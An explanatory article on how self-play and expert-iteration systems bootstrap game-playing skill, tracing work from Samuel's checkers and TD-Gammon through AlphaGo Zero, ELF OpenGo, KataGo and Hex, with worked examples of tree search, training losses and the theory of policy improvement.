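# How self-play systems bootstrap capability from a weak starting point

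## What is self-play, and what does a system need before it can start?

In self-play, an AI system trains by supplying its own opponent or its own tasks. A chess program, for example, plays both White and Black, and a language model learning mathematics writes the problems it then tries to solve. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the older sense of the word, which covers only games, and defines self-play by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also includes training in which a model generates its own tasks.

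Someone who has just learned the rules of checkers can practise this way alone, playing both sides. The first games are poor, but each one ends and the rules determine which side won. After a while, the player notices that the side that moves its back row early tends to lose. Both sides then keep their back rows in place, so winning takes a better strategy. This process is called bootstrapping. Each round of learning builds on the last, without a stronger teacher. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes the effect as a curriculum. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the tasks keep getting harder.

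Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a reward, a number that measures how well it did. In a board game the reward is typically 1 for a win and 0 or −1 for a loss, and the system receives it only at the end of the game. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible move. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and in modern systems a neural network usually computes it. The value of a state is the average reward a player will collect from that state onwards by following the policy. The rules of the game fix the reward, but the system has to estimate the value, and its early estimates are mostly noise.

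A policy network picks a move at a glance. Search is slower: the program tries out possible continuations before it moves. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the combination of look-ahead with a scoring function back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades game programs looked ahead by minimax, which examines every move and assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which arrived in 2006, samples instead. The program runs thousands of simulated games from the current position. In each one it first follows the branches that it has already explored, choosing at every step the move with the highest score:

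r/n + c·√(log N / n)

Here r is the total reward from earlier simulations through that move, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have gone well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. Once the simulation reaches a new position, the program either finishes the game with random moves or uses a value network to estimate the result. It adds that result to the record of every move on the path. After the simulations, it plays the move it has explored most.

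All this work yields one move for one position. Distillation makes the work reusable by training a fast network to reproduce the moves that the slow search selected in many positions, so the network learns to pick similar moves without searching.

A self-play system also needs a verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. In a game, the rules do this. Elsewhere, the verifier may be a code interpreter that runs tests, a proof checker or another model. These differ greatly in reliability, and Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers with guarantees of soundness, calling the others "judges".

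### Expert iteration and self-play

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone in 2017, combined two separate ideas. It learned from its own search, and it played against itself.

Learning from one's own search is called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name and tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The paper calls the search the expert and the neural network that learns from it the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself, and the expert searches positions collected from those games and records the moves it rates best. A new apprentice learns to imitate those choices, then guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger. Anthony and colleagues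 compare this to a human player whose study sharpens their intuition, which then makes further study more productive.

They also measured the two halves of the loop separately. After training on about 400,000 searched positions, a network that did no searching won 87 of 162 games against the MCTS it had learned from, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. Search that used the network beat plain search in 97% of games. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but using the extra time to run twice as many plain simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

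Self-play only supplies the positions in this loop, and a single-player puzzle could supply them too. For this reason, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has called expert iteration "orthogonal to self-play". He points to MuZero, a later DeepMind system that he thinks uses the same framework on single-player games, and says the early examples just happened to be board games.

### Two early programs

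*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by Arthur Samuel of IBM, describes a program that learned partly by playing itself. It started with the rules, a procedure for looking a few moves ahead, and a list of 38 board features that might matter, of which it used 16 at a time. It scored a position by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The program had to learn the weights, including whether each feature was good or bad.

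Samuel's first attempts to have one player learn from both sides of the board mostly failed, so he split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel took three losses as a sign that Alpha's adjustments weren't working, so the program then set Alpha's leading weight to zero.

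Samuel used search to adjust Alpha, moving its score for each position slightly towards the score that look-ahead produced a little later in the game. This makes the program an ancestor of expert iteration as well as of self-play. Samuel also saw that a program that only makes its own scores agree with one another could succeed by scoring something useless, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes. To prevent that, he set one term himself, the advantage in pieces, and did not let the program change it.

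Partway through a first series of 28 games, some fairly good amateurs found Samuel's checkers program "tricky but beatable". By the end it was described as "a better-than-average player", though its learning was erratic. Samuel reported a much stronger program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), but it still could not outplay checkers masters.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that played both sides of each game. Its neural network estimated the likely outcome of a position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate for the side whose turn it was. In the first experiments, the network started with random weights, and its only input was the number of checkers at each location. After each move, the program changed the weights to bring its previous estimate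 closer to its new one, a method called temporal difference learning (the "TD" in the name). At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the new estimate, so over many games information about who won spread back to earlier positions.

After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from human experts' games and used features he had designed by hand. When he added those features to the self-taught network, it improved a great deal. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. Version 2.1, which had much more training and a short search during play, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The program that came close to the best humans therefore had human knowledge in its inputs. During training, TD-Gammon evaluated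 only the positions one move away, so it is an example of self-play without expert iteration.

Samuel reported his program's strength by quoting human opponents, and Tesauro reported points per game. Later work on games often uses Elo ratings, which put players on a single scale based on their results against one another. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. *Truth From Zero* (2017) gives the usual rule of thumb that a 200-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 75%. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, beat the chess program Stockfish 64–36, which corresponds to a gap of only about 100 points. If a program has played only versions of itself, its rating compares it only with those versions.

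### What counts as a weak start

A self-play loop can begin from very little, but it needs some way to recognise success, and it has to succeed now and then.

For a game program, the weak starting point is the rules plus a network whose random weights encode no knowledge of the game. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can use them to simulate as many games as it has time for. Tesauro contrasts this with financial markets, where a program might have only a fixed amount of historical data.

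Even when a system has the rules, learning can fail to start if its games never end. A game of backgammon between two random players often lasts several hundred or even several thousand steps, compared with 50 or 60 between people. It does end, partly because of the dice and partly because checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them. Tesauro notes that random players in a game without dice might repeat the same cycle forever, and the network would then never receive a reward to learn from.

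A weak starting point would hardly matter if some procedure could efficiently improve any policy, however bad. A commenter on the post *Capability amplification* notes that one could then apply the procedure repeatedly to a network with random weights until the network solved the full problem. The commenter means this as a caution, because finding such a procedure is no easier than solving the problem itself. In board games, the rules make search possible, and search provides much of the improvement, but most other problems have nothing comparable.

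For a language model, the weak starting point is a pretrained model plus a verifier. Pretraining means training a network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a large collection of text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes collections that range from hundreds of gigabytes to over a hundred trillion tokens. The resulting base model has learned from textbooks, program code and worked solutions, but its training has rewarded likely text, whether or not it is correct.

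In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program scores each one, perhaps giving 1 for a correct final number and 0 for anything else. Training then makes answers like the successful ones more likely and answers like the failures less likely. The problems may come from people or, in self-play, from a model.

Self-play from a base model is called "zero-data", which is accurate in that nobody supplies further tasks or solutions. But the model starts with a vast amount of human knowledge, while TD-Gammon's first networks had none. Yang and colleagues also use "self-improvement" loosely, allowing verifiers and even teacher models as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision.

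The language model also has to succeed sometimes. If every answer to a problem fails, every reward is 0 and training has no basis for favoring one answer over another. A common measure of how likely a model is to succeed is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem in a share p of independent attempts, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% solve rate therefore has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%, so a batch of 64 attempts will almost always include a success to learn from.

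The third kind of weak start lacks even a verifier for the hard tasks. The model can answer only the simplest questions, and no program can check answers to difficult ones. In iterated amplification, a method described by OpenAI, people break a slightly larger task into pieces the model can already handle. The model then trains on the combined solution to learn to do the larger task directly, and the process repeats with larger tasks. Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this to the tree search used in Go, which is replaced by applying a question-answering system several times, first to split a question and then to answer the parts. OpenAI notes that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, such as who won the game, while iterated amplification has to build its signal gradually, starting from the small tasks.

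## How did AlphaGo Zero get from random moves to superhuman Go?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has up to 362 possible moves each turn, including passing, and *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that a game often runs past 250 moves. No computer can examine every continuation. Counting captured stones is also a poor way to judge who is winning, because a player can give up a group in one corner and gain more elsewhere.

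DeepMind's earlier Go programs started from human games. The original AlphaGo learned to predict expert moves, improved by playing against itself, and chose its moves with MCTS. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind later named these versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say they gave the program the rules, a network shaped to fit a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They also tuned the search settings on a preliminary training run.

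Human Go players usually stop when both can see whose territory is whose, and agree on which stones are dead. A program that has just started learning can't do that, so AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position without judgement. Games also ended if they reached 722 moves, so every game produced a result to learn from, even when both sides were playing at random.

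### One training cycle

The network takes in the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. It outputs p, a list of probabilities for all the possible moves, and v, an estimate of the result for the player about to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for these two jobs. Training begins with random weights.

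The program then plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 MCTS simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It ends each simulation with the network's estimate v instead of a playout, which would finish the game with quick random moves.

For each move it has considered in a position, the search stores three numbers:

- P, the probability that the network gave the move;
- N, the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far;
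- Q, the average value of the positions that those simulations reached.

A simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + N)

Total visits is the sum of N over all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term, U, is a bonus for rarely tried moves, as in plain MCTS, but it also favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. U shrinks as N grows, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q. The simulation keeps choosing moves this way until it reaches a position that isn't in the search tree yet. The network evaluates that position once, producing v and a set of move probabilities. The search then goes back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q with v.

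The paper doesn't give the value of c. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0 in *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's open-source reimplementation of the method, and got the strongest player with 1.5. A low c leaves moves unexplored, while a high c spreads the search so widely that it cannot look far ahead.

Suppose that a position has only three moves, that the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that c is 1.5. After 25 simulations, the search has visited them 4, 18 and 3 times, and their average values are −0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The square root of 25 is 5, so the bonuses are:

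| | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 4 | −0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Move B | 0.3 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Move C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The next simulation goes to B. If the values stay the same, that extra visit lowers B's bonus just enough for the following simulation to go to A. The search occasionally returns to A because the network rated it so highly, but most simulations go to B. By 100 simulations the visit counts are roughly 10, 80 and 10.

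Those counts become the improved move probabilities, π. Each move's share is N^(1/τ) divided by the sum of N^(1/τ) over all moves, where τ is a "temperature". With τ = 1, the shares are proportional to the visits, so here π is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each game with τ = 1, for variety, and after that always played the most visited move.

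If the search had found all three moves equally good, it would have visited them roughly in proportion to P, as Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Then π would have been close to p, and the network would have learned little from this position about which move to choose.

If the network gives a move a very low probability P, the search might never simulate it, however good it is. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the probabilities at the position where the search begins, using 25% noise and 75% network probabilities. Most of the moves this promotes are bad, but the search can still reject them.

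When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program goes back over the game and labels each position with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The record of a position s is then (s, π, z). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the network's prediction of the result. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is 0.8², or 0.64. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is the negative of the sum, over all moves, of π times the logarithm of p. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant set to 0.0001, different from the c in the search. This term discourages large weights to keep the network from memorising its recent games.

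For the three moves in the example, the cross-entropy is

−(0.1·log 0.6 + 0.8·log 0.3 + 0.1·log 0.1) ≈ 1.24

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It can't fall to zero, because the target itself is spread over several moves. If the network matched the target exactly, the cross-entropy would be about 0.64, so training can remove about 0.61. The network produces its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the pressure on each score is the difference between π and p. That is −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and zero for C. The next time this position or a similar one comes up, the network will lean more towards B before any search begins.

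Each training step used 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, with both using search. The new network began generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. A network that was only as strong as the current best would pass this test by chance about 2% of the time. The best network then generated another 25,000 games, and the cycle repeated. AlphaZero later dropped the test and always used the latest network.

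To save time, the program resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, but a network that is still learning may resign games it could have won. DeepMind turned resignation off in 10% of games to measure how often the program won after it would have resigned, and set the threshold to keep that share below 5%. Tian and colleagues had this problem in their reimplementation. Early in training, their network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. They worked around this by training on equal numbers of wins for Black and White.

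### Three days, then forty

The first run lasted about three days and generated 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it won 100–0 against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same two-hour time limits as in that match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 across many machines.

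Training took far more hardware than playing. Silver and colleagues don't state how many machines generated the games, but at 0.4 seconds per move and perhaps 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games amount to about 12 years of play. To fit that into three days, roughly 1,500 copies of the program had to play at once.

For the second run, DeepMind started again from random weights with a network twice as deep. It trained for 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the programs received these Elo ratings:

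| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In a separate match at longer time limits, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, close to the about 87 wins that the gap in their ratings predicts. The bottom row shows the network playing alone, without search. It was rated less than 100 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors (GPUs) and had beaten a professional.

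Ratings based only on games between versions of one program tend to be too high, so Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in theirs. Tian and colleagues show that if each network plays only the one before it, the rating rises whenever the newer network wins, even if it has become worse against older versions. Comparing networks at shorter intervals raised the final rating further. When they played all the saved networks against one another, they found a period of training in which the program had become weaker, which the Elo curve did not show. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's learning as smooth, while Tian and colleagues saw large swings in strength throughout their own training run.

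The matches in the AlphaGo Zero paper were all against other programs, so the evidence that it was superhuman is that it beat programs that had beaten humans. This evidence is strong because one of those programs, AlphaGo Master, had not lost any of its 60 games against humans. ELF OpenGo later provided a more direct test of the method. It won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who each played it five times. The professionals had no time limit, while the program had 50 seconds a move. The version that played was a prototype whose code had changed during training, but the final model, which Tian and colleagues trained from scratch with a fixed procedure, was about 150 Elo points stronger.

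### Would human games have helped?

To find out what self-play added, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict the moves humans had played in games from KGS, an online Go server. At first, the player built on this network was much better than AlphaGo Zero, which was still close to random. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating it.

The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves played, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger network after 40 days. Past a certain point, a program can get better at Go without playing more like a professional. Tian and colleagues' program kept getting stronger long after its agreement with professionals levelled off at around 46% early in training.

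According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but the paper's table of results shows the opposite. The average squared error was 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero's.

This comparison shows that self-play worked better than imitating those human games, but it doesn't test whether a program could gain from starting with human games and then switching to self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. But Master also had hand-designed input features and still used quick playouts in its search, so human data may not be what held it back.

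Self-play accounts for only part of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say that the new algorithm mattered most. In the paper's experiments, the network's design also made a large difference. The team trained four networks on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and used the same search with each. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the move probabilities and the value in one network added about 600 more.

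### What it learned, and when

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, capturing stones wherever it could. By 19 hours, its games involved territory, influence, and the survival of groups of stones. A game from 70 hours into training had several battles at once and ended in a half-point win.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players have worked out over centuries. It played some of them for a time and then dropped them. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played the "3-3 invasion", which is common among professionals. Later it more often played a previously unknown variation.

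Tian and colleagues found only a weak tendency for a program like this to learn the game backwards, from the end to the opening. Backward learning is plausible because the search can at first rely only on simulations that reach finished positions, and what the network learns from those should then spread back towards the opening, as results did in TD-Gammon. To test this, they measured how often their program agreed with their strong prototype at different points in training. Agreement on the first 60 moves lagged behind, but agreement on moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate. They traced much of the lag in the opening to a temporary problem early in training. They guess that the network quickly learns easy positions from all stages of the game, then spends the rest of training on the hard ones.

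People learn ladders in their first few Go lessons, but AlphaGo Zero, surprisingly, learned them much later in its training than other basic ideas. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move, and the other escapes by one step each time. The chase succeeds if it reaches the edge, and fails if the fleeing stones first connect to a friendly stone in their path. Every move is forced, so a person can follow the zigzag across the board and see how it ends.

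Tian and colleagues built a set of 100 ladder positions to test their program. Its performance on them rose and fell during training and got worse for a while each time they reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Searching with 6,400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training. They suspect the cause is the convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The stone that decides a ladder may be on the far side of the board, so such a network may memorise particular cases. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) looked for knowledge of ladders inside trained networks, using positions from human games, and also concluded that programs of this kind struggle to recognise ladders fully.

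### The falling cost of repeating it

ELF OpenGo confirmed that a separate team could get the same result, but doing so took 2,000 GPUs. The program became superhuman nine days into a 16-day run that produced about 20 million games.

KataGo, a program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, started from random play, as AlphaGo Zero had. It overtook ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, using roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Part of this efficiency came from correcting an imbalance in the original method. A full search on every move gives the network many examples of good moves, but each game supplies only one result for learning to predict the winner. KataGo did a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, so it finished more games in the same time. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the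 end, because errors in those predictions show which part of the board it misjudged, and the game's result alone does not.

KataGo relies more on knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero did, because some of its inputs and training targets are specific to the game. Wu found that these inputs and targets helped considerably. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes KataGo as a state-of-the-art open-source program.

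The cost has since dropped further. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo with the help of AI coding tools. In a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that a project that once needed a team of scientists and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. His own version wasn't finished then. On *AutoGo*, the public page for his code, he says that his best model "plays OK but has some bugs", which he blames on the Tromp-Taylor rules. These rules count every stone left on the board as alive, so a model that trains on them can misjudge groups that a human would consider dead.

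### The same loop on Hex

Anthony and colleagues developed expert iteration independently. They estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their own system. The first version of their paper on Hex came out after DeepMind had submitted its paper to a journal but before the journal published it.

They used a 9×9 Hex board and started with plain MCTS as the expert. Later experts also used the apprentice network's move probabilities, through a bonus much like U. After collecting about 550,000 positions, they added a value estimate to the network and continued for another 7.4 million positions. For comparison, they also continued training for the same length of time without the value estimate, which produced a clearly weaker player.

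One of their experiments compared π with another training target. One network learned to predict only the move that the search finally chose, which in the three-move example would mean a target of 0, 1 and 0. The other learned π, the full distribution of visits, as AlphaGo Zero does. Both networks failed to predict the search's top choice about 47% of the time, but the one trained on the full distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit counts are similar, so the network is penalized only slightly for confusing them, and training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

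Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method that trains by playing games with the network alone, without search, and then making the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The original AlphaGo had used REINFORCE to improve on human play. Starting from the same network, expert iteration gained strength faster and improved in every round, with little difference between runs. It did better still when the team retrained more often and kept data from earlier rounds instead of starting each round with an empty dataset.

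The final test was against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with a hand-built theorem prover for ruling out bad moves. The self-taught player ran 10,000 simulations per move throughout:

| MoHex 1.0's search | Games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds per move, with its endgame solver | 55.6% |

In the last of these matches, MoHex took over six times as long per move as its opponent. A newer version, MoHex 2.0, was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board, but the team could not obtain it. They therefore call their program competitive with the best but don't claim it was the best, particularly on the larger boards that tournaments use.

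The Hex system worked without several parts of AlphaGo Zero. New networks didn't have to pass a test before replacing old ones, and Anthony and colleagues didn't find that they needed one. The system also added no noise to the search, because its selection rule already ensured that every move in the starting position was tried at least once. The value estimate came from games between copies of the fast apprentice, since playing enough games with the full search would have taken too much computation. AlphaGo Zero evaluated new positions with its network alone, while the Hex system averaged its network's estimate with the result of a random playout.

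## Why does each round of search and learning make the player stronger?

Each round of training brings AlphaGo Zero's network closer to the choices of its own search. This helps only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, and if the network learns enough of that improvement for the next search to build on. Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does from each position (policy evaluation) and using those estimates to choose better moves (policy improvement).

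The argument for the second step is short. Suppose a player follows a policy π, and let Q(s,a) be the average result of making move a in position s and then returning to π for the rest of the game. The value of the position under π is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often π picks each move:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s)·Q(s,a)

V(s) is the average of the moves' Q values under π, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. If the player picks the move with the highest Q once and then follows π, the expected result is therefore at least V(s). The same holds on every later turn, so a player who always picks the highest Q does at least as well as π from every position.

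In a two-player game, Q also depends on the opponent, so the argument guarantees improvement only against that opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the old version of the program.

It also assumes exact values, but a program has only estimates. If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the move that looks best may be up to 2ε worse than the best move, because its own estimate may be ε too high and the better move's ε too low. Over a long game, such losses can outweigh the improvement. Distillation can add more error because the network uses the same weights for every position, so training it to match the search in one position changes its output in others. No theorem guarantees that AlphaGo Zero's network gets stronger in every round.

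Looking further ahead usually reduces the first kind of error. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a network that prefers a move that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply for the opponent, lowers its estimate of the move and spends more simulations on a safer one. Where the search reaches the end of the game, it needs no estimate because the result is known.

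### A game with counters

Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. A program keeps a table with a value for each pile size, all starting at 0 for "unknown". Each round, it uses the previous round's table to look one move ahead from each pile, and records the value of the best move. Taking the last counter is worth +1. Any other move leaves a pile for the opponent, so it is worth the negative of that pile's value in the table.

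| Round | What the program learns about the player to move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 counters win |
| 2 | 4 lose |
| 3 | 5–7 win |
| 4 | 8 lose |
| 5 | 9–11 win |
| 6 | 12 lose |

In round 2, for example, the program records 4 counters as a loss, because every move from 4 leaves the opponent with 1, 2 or 3, which the table already lists as wins. In round 3, it records 5, 6 and 7 as wins, because a player with any of those can leave 4. The program never looks more than one move ahead, but each look-ahead uses the results stored in earlier rounds, so after six rounds the table contains the result of a game that lasts six moves with best play.

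### What lets the loop start and keep going

AlphaGo Zero couldn't work through every position like this, so it had to learn from games. Its first games were close to random, but even random games are useful because the rules determine the true winner.

In the counter game, a random player facing another random player wins 33% of games when it has to move from 4 counters, 46% from 8 and 49.6% from 12. All three piles lose against perfect play, and the random player's win rate is below 50% in each case, though by a shrinking margin. A program that knew the exact win rate under random play for every pile and looked one move ahead would play perfectly from any pile of up to 13. Its first mistake would come at 14, where it would leave 13 counters instead of 12. In the next round, with the improved player on both sides, the player facing 12 would lose every time, so the mistake at 14 would disappear.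 In practice, the win rates are hard to measure, because telling 49.6% from 50% takes tens of thousands of games.

A copy of the program is also an opponent of the right strength. Starting from 13 counters, a random player beats a perfect one in at most 1 game in 27, because it has to find the only winning move three times in a row. It would lose nearly every game and learn little about which moves were better. Against another random player it wins about half its games, and because both sides improve together, the games stay close.

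Adapting the training material to the learner may help outside games too. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tested networks on real text, images and music after training them without any natural data. It reports that the networks improved predictably with more computation when self-play chose the programs they learned from, and much more slowly when the choice was fixed.

The third support is the network's ability to apply what it has learned to positions it has never seen. The table takes 50 rounds to show that a pile of 100 counters loses. After round 4, when the losing piles so far are 4 and 8, a learner that generalises could extrapolate that every multiple of 4 loses and skip the other 46 rounds. This rule is correct because a player can always answer the opponent's move so that the two moves together remove 4 counters. Generalising is necessary in Go, where a program rarely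 sees the same position twice outside the opening and a table would hardly ever help.

Whether a network learns the pattern depends on the game. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, which is related to the counter game but has several heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning rule is easy to compute. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses if every column contains an even number of 1s. But the rule depends on every heap, so if one is hidden, the rest may give no hint about who is winning, whereas part of a Go board usually does.

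The program learned to play Nim on small boards, but it could handle fewer than 10 heaps, while Zhou and Riis say one might have expected more than 50. On larger boards, its value estimates were no better than guessing, and its move probabilities didn't help guide the search. The search then produced little the network could learn from, so the loop stalled, even though the rules were simple and every game had a true winner.

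### What the visit counts approximate

AlphaGo Zero trains on visit shares instead of simply picking the move with the highest Q. DeepMind's engineers designed the selection rule Q + U by hand, and a theory of why it works came later, from Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They show that the visit shares approximate the solution to a well-defined problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximise

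Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(p, y)

Here p is the network's original move probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y has moved from them. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The first term favours moves with high values, and the second is a penalty for departing from the network's opinion. The size of the penalty is

λ = c·√N/(N + number of moves)

where N is the number of simulations so far and c is the exploration constant from U. Each simulation goes to the move whose extra visit would raise the total fastest. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

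In the earlier three-move example, the network probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the values were −0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and c was 1.5. For 100 simulations, the exact solution is about 0.10, 0.80 and 0.09, which nearly matches the visit counts of 10, 80 and 10. With the same values and the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero used, the second move's share would rise to 94%.

This formula also explains why search can improve the policy, again assuming the values are right. Choosing y = p incurs no penalty, so the best y must score at least as high as p even after subtracting its own penalty. Its average value must therefore be at least as high as p's. In the example, the average value rises from 0.01 under the network's probabilities to about 0.41 under the search's.

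With few simulations, visit counts are a poor approximation of the exact solution. Five simulations can only produce shares in steps of a fifth, and a good move the search finds late may not collect many visits. A move the search never tries can't gain any share. Grill and colleagues tested a version of the search that used the exact solution instead of counts on the Atari video game Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations per move, this version learned faster and scored much higher than the original. From about 24 simulations on, the two were comparable.

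### Improvement with only two simulations

If there are more moves than simulations, the search can't try every move, and trying only the ones the network rates highest can make play worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player that picked moves at random with those probabilities would average 0.2. A search that examined only the two most probable moves would always play one of them and average 0.

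For each move, the program draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, and adds it to the logarithm of the probability that the network's policy gives the move. The move with the highest total is then a random draw from that policy. The program takes as many of the moves with the highest totals as it can examine and uses the search to find their values. It then adds to each of their totals a bonus that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest result.

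Adding the bonus can't lower the average value. Without it, the program would play the move with the highest total, which is equivalent to drawing a move from the network's policy. The bonus can change that choice only to a move with a higher value, so for every set of random numbers, the program does at least as well as it would by drawing from the policy. In the counterexample, two draws include the good move about 49% of the time, so a large enough bonus raises the average from 0.2 to 0.49.

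The program also trains the network on the values it found. Moves it never examined get the network's average value, so the lack of information counts neither for nor against them.

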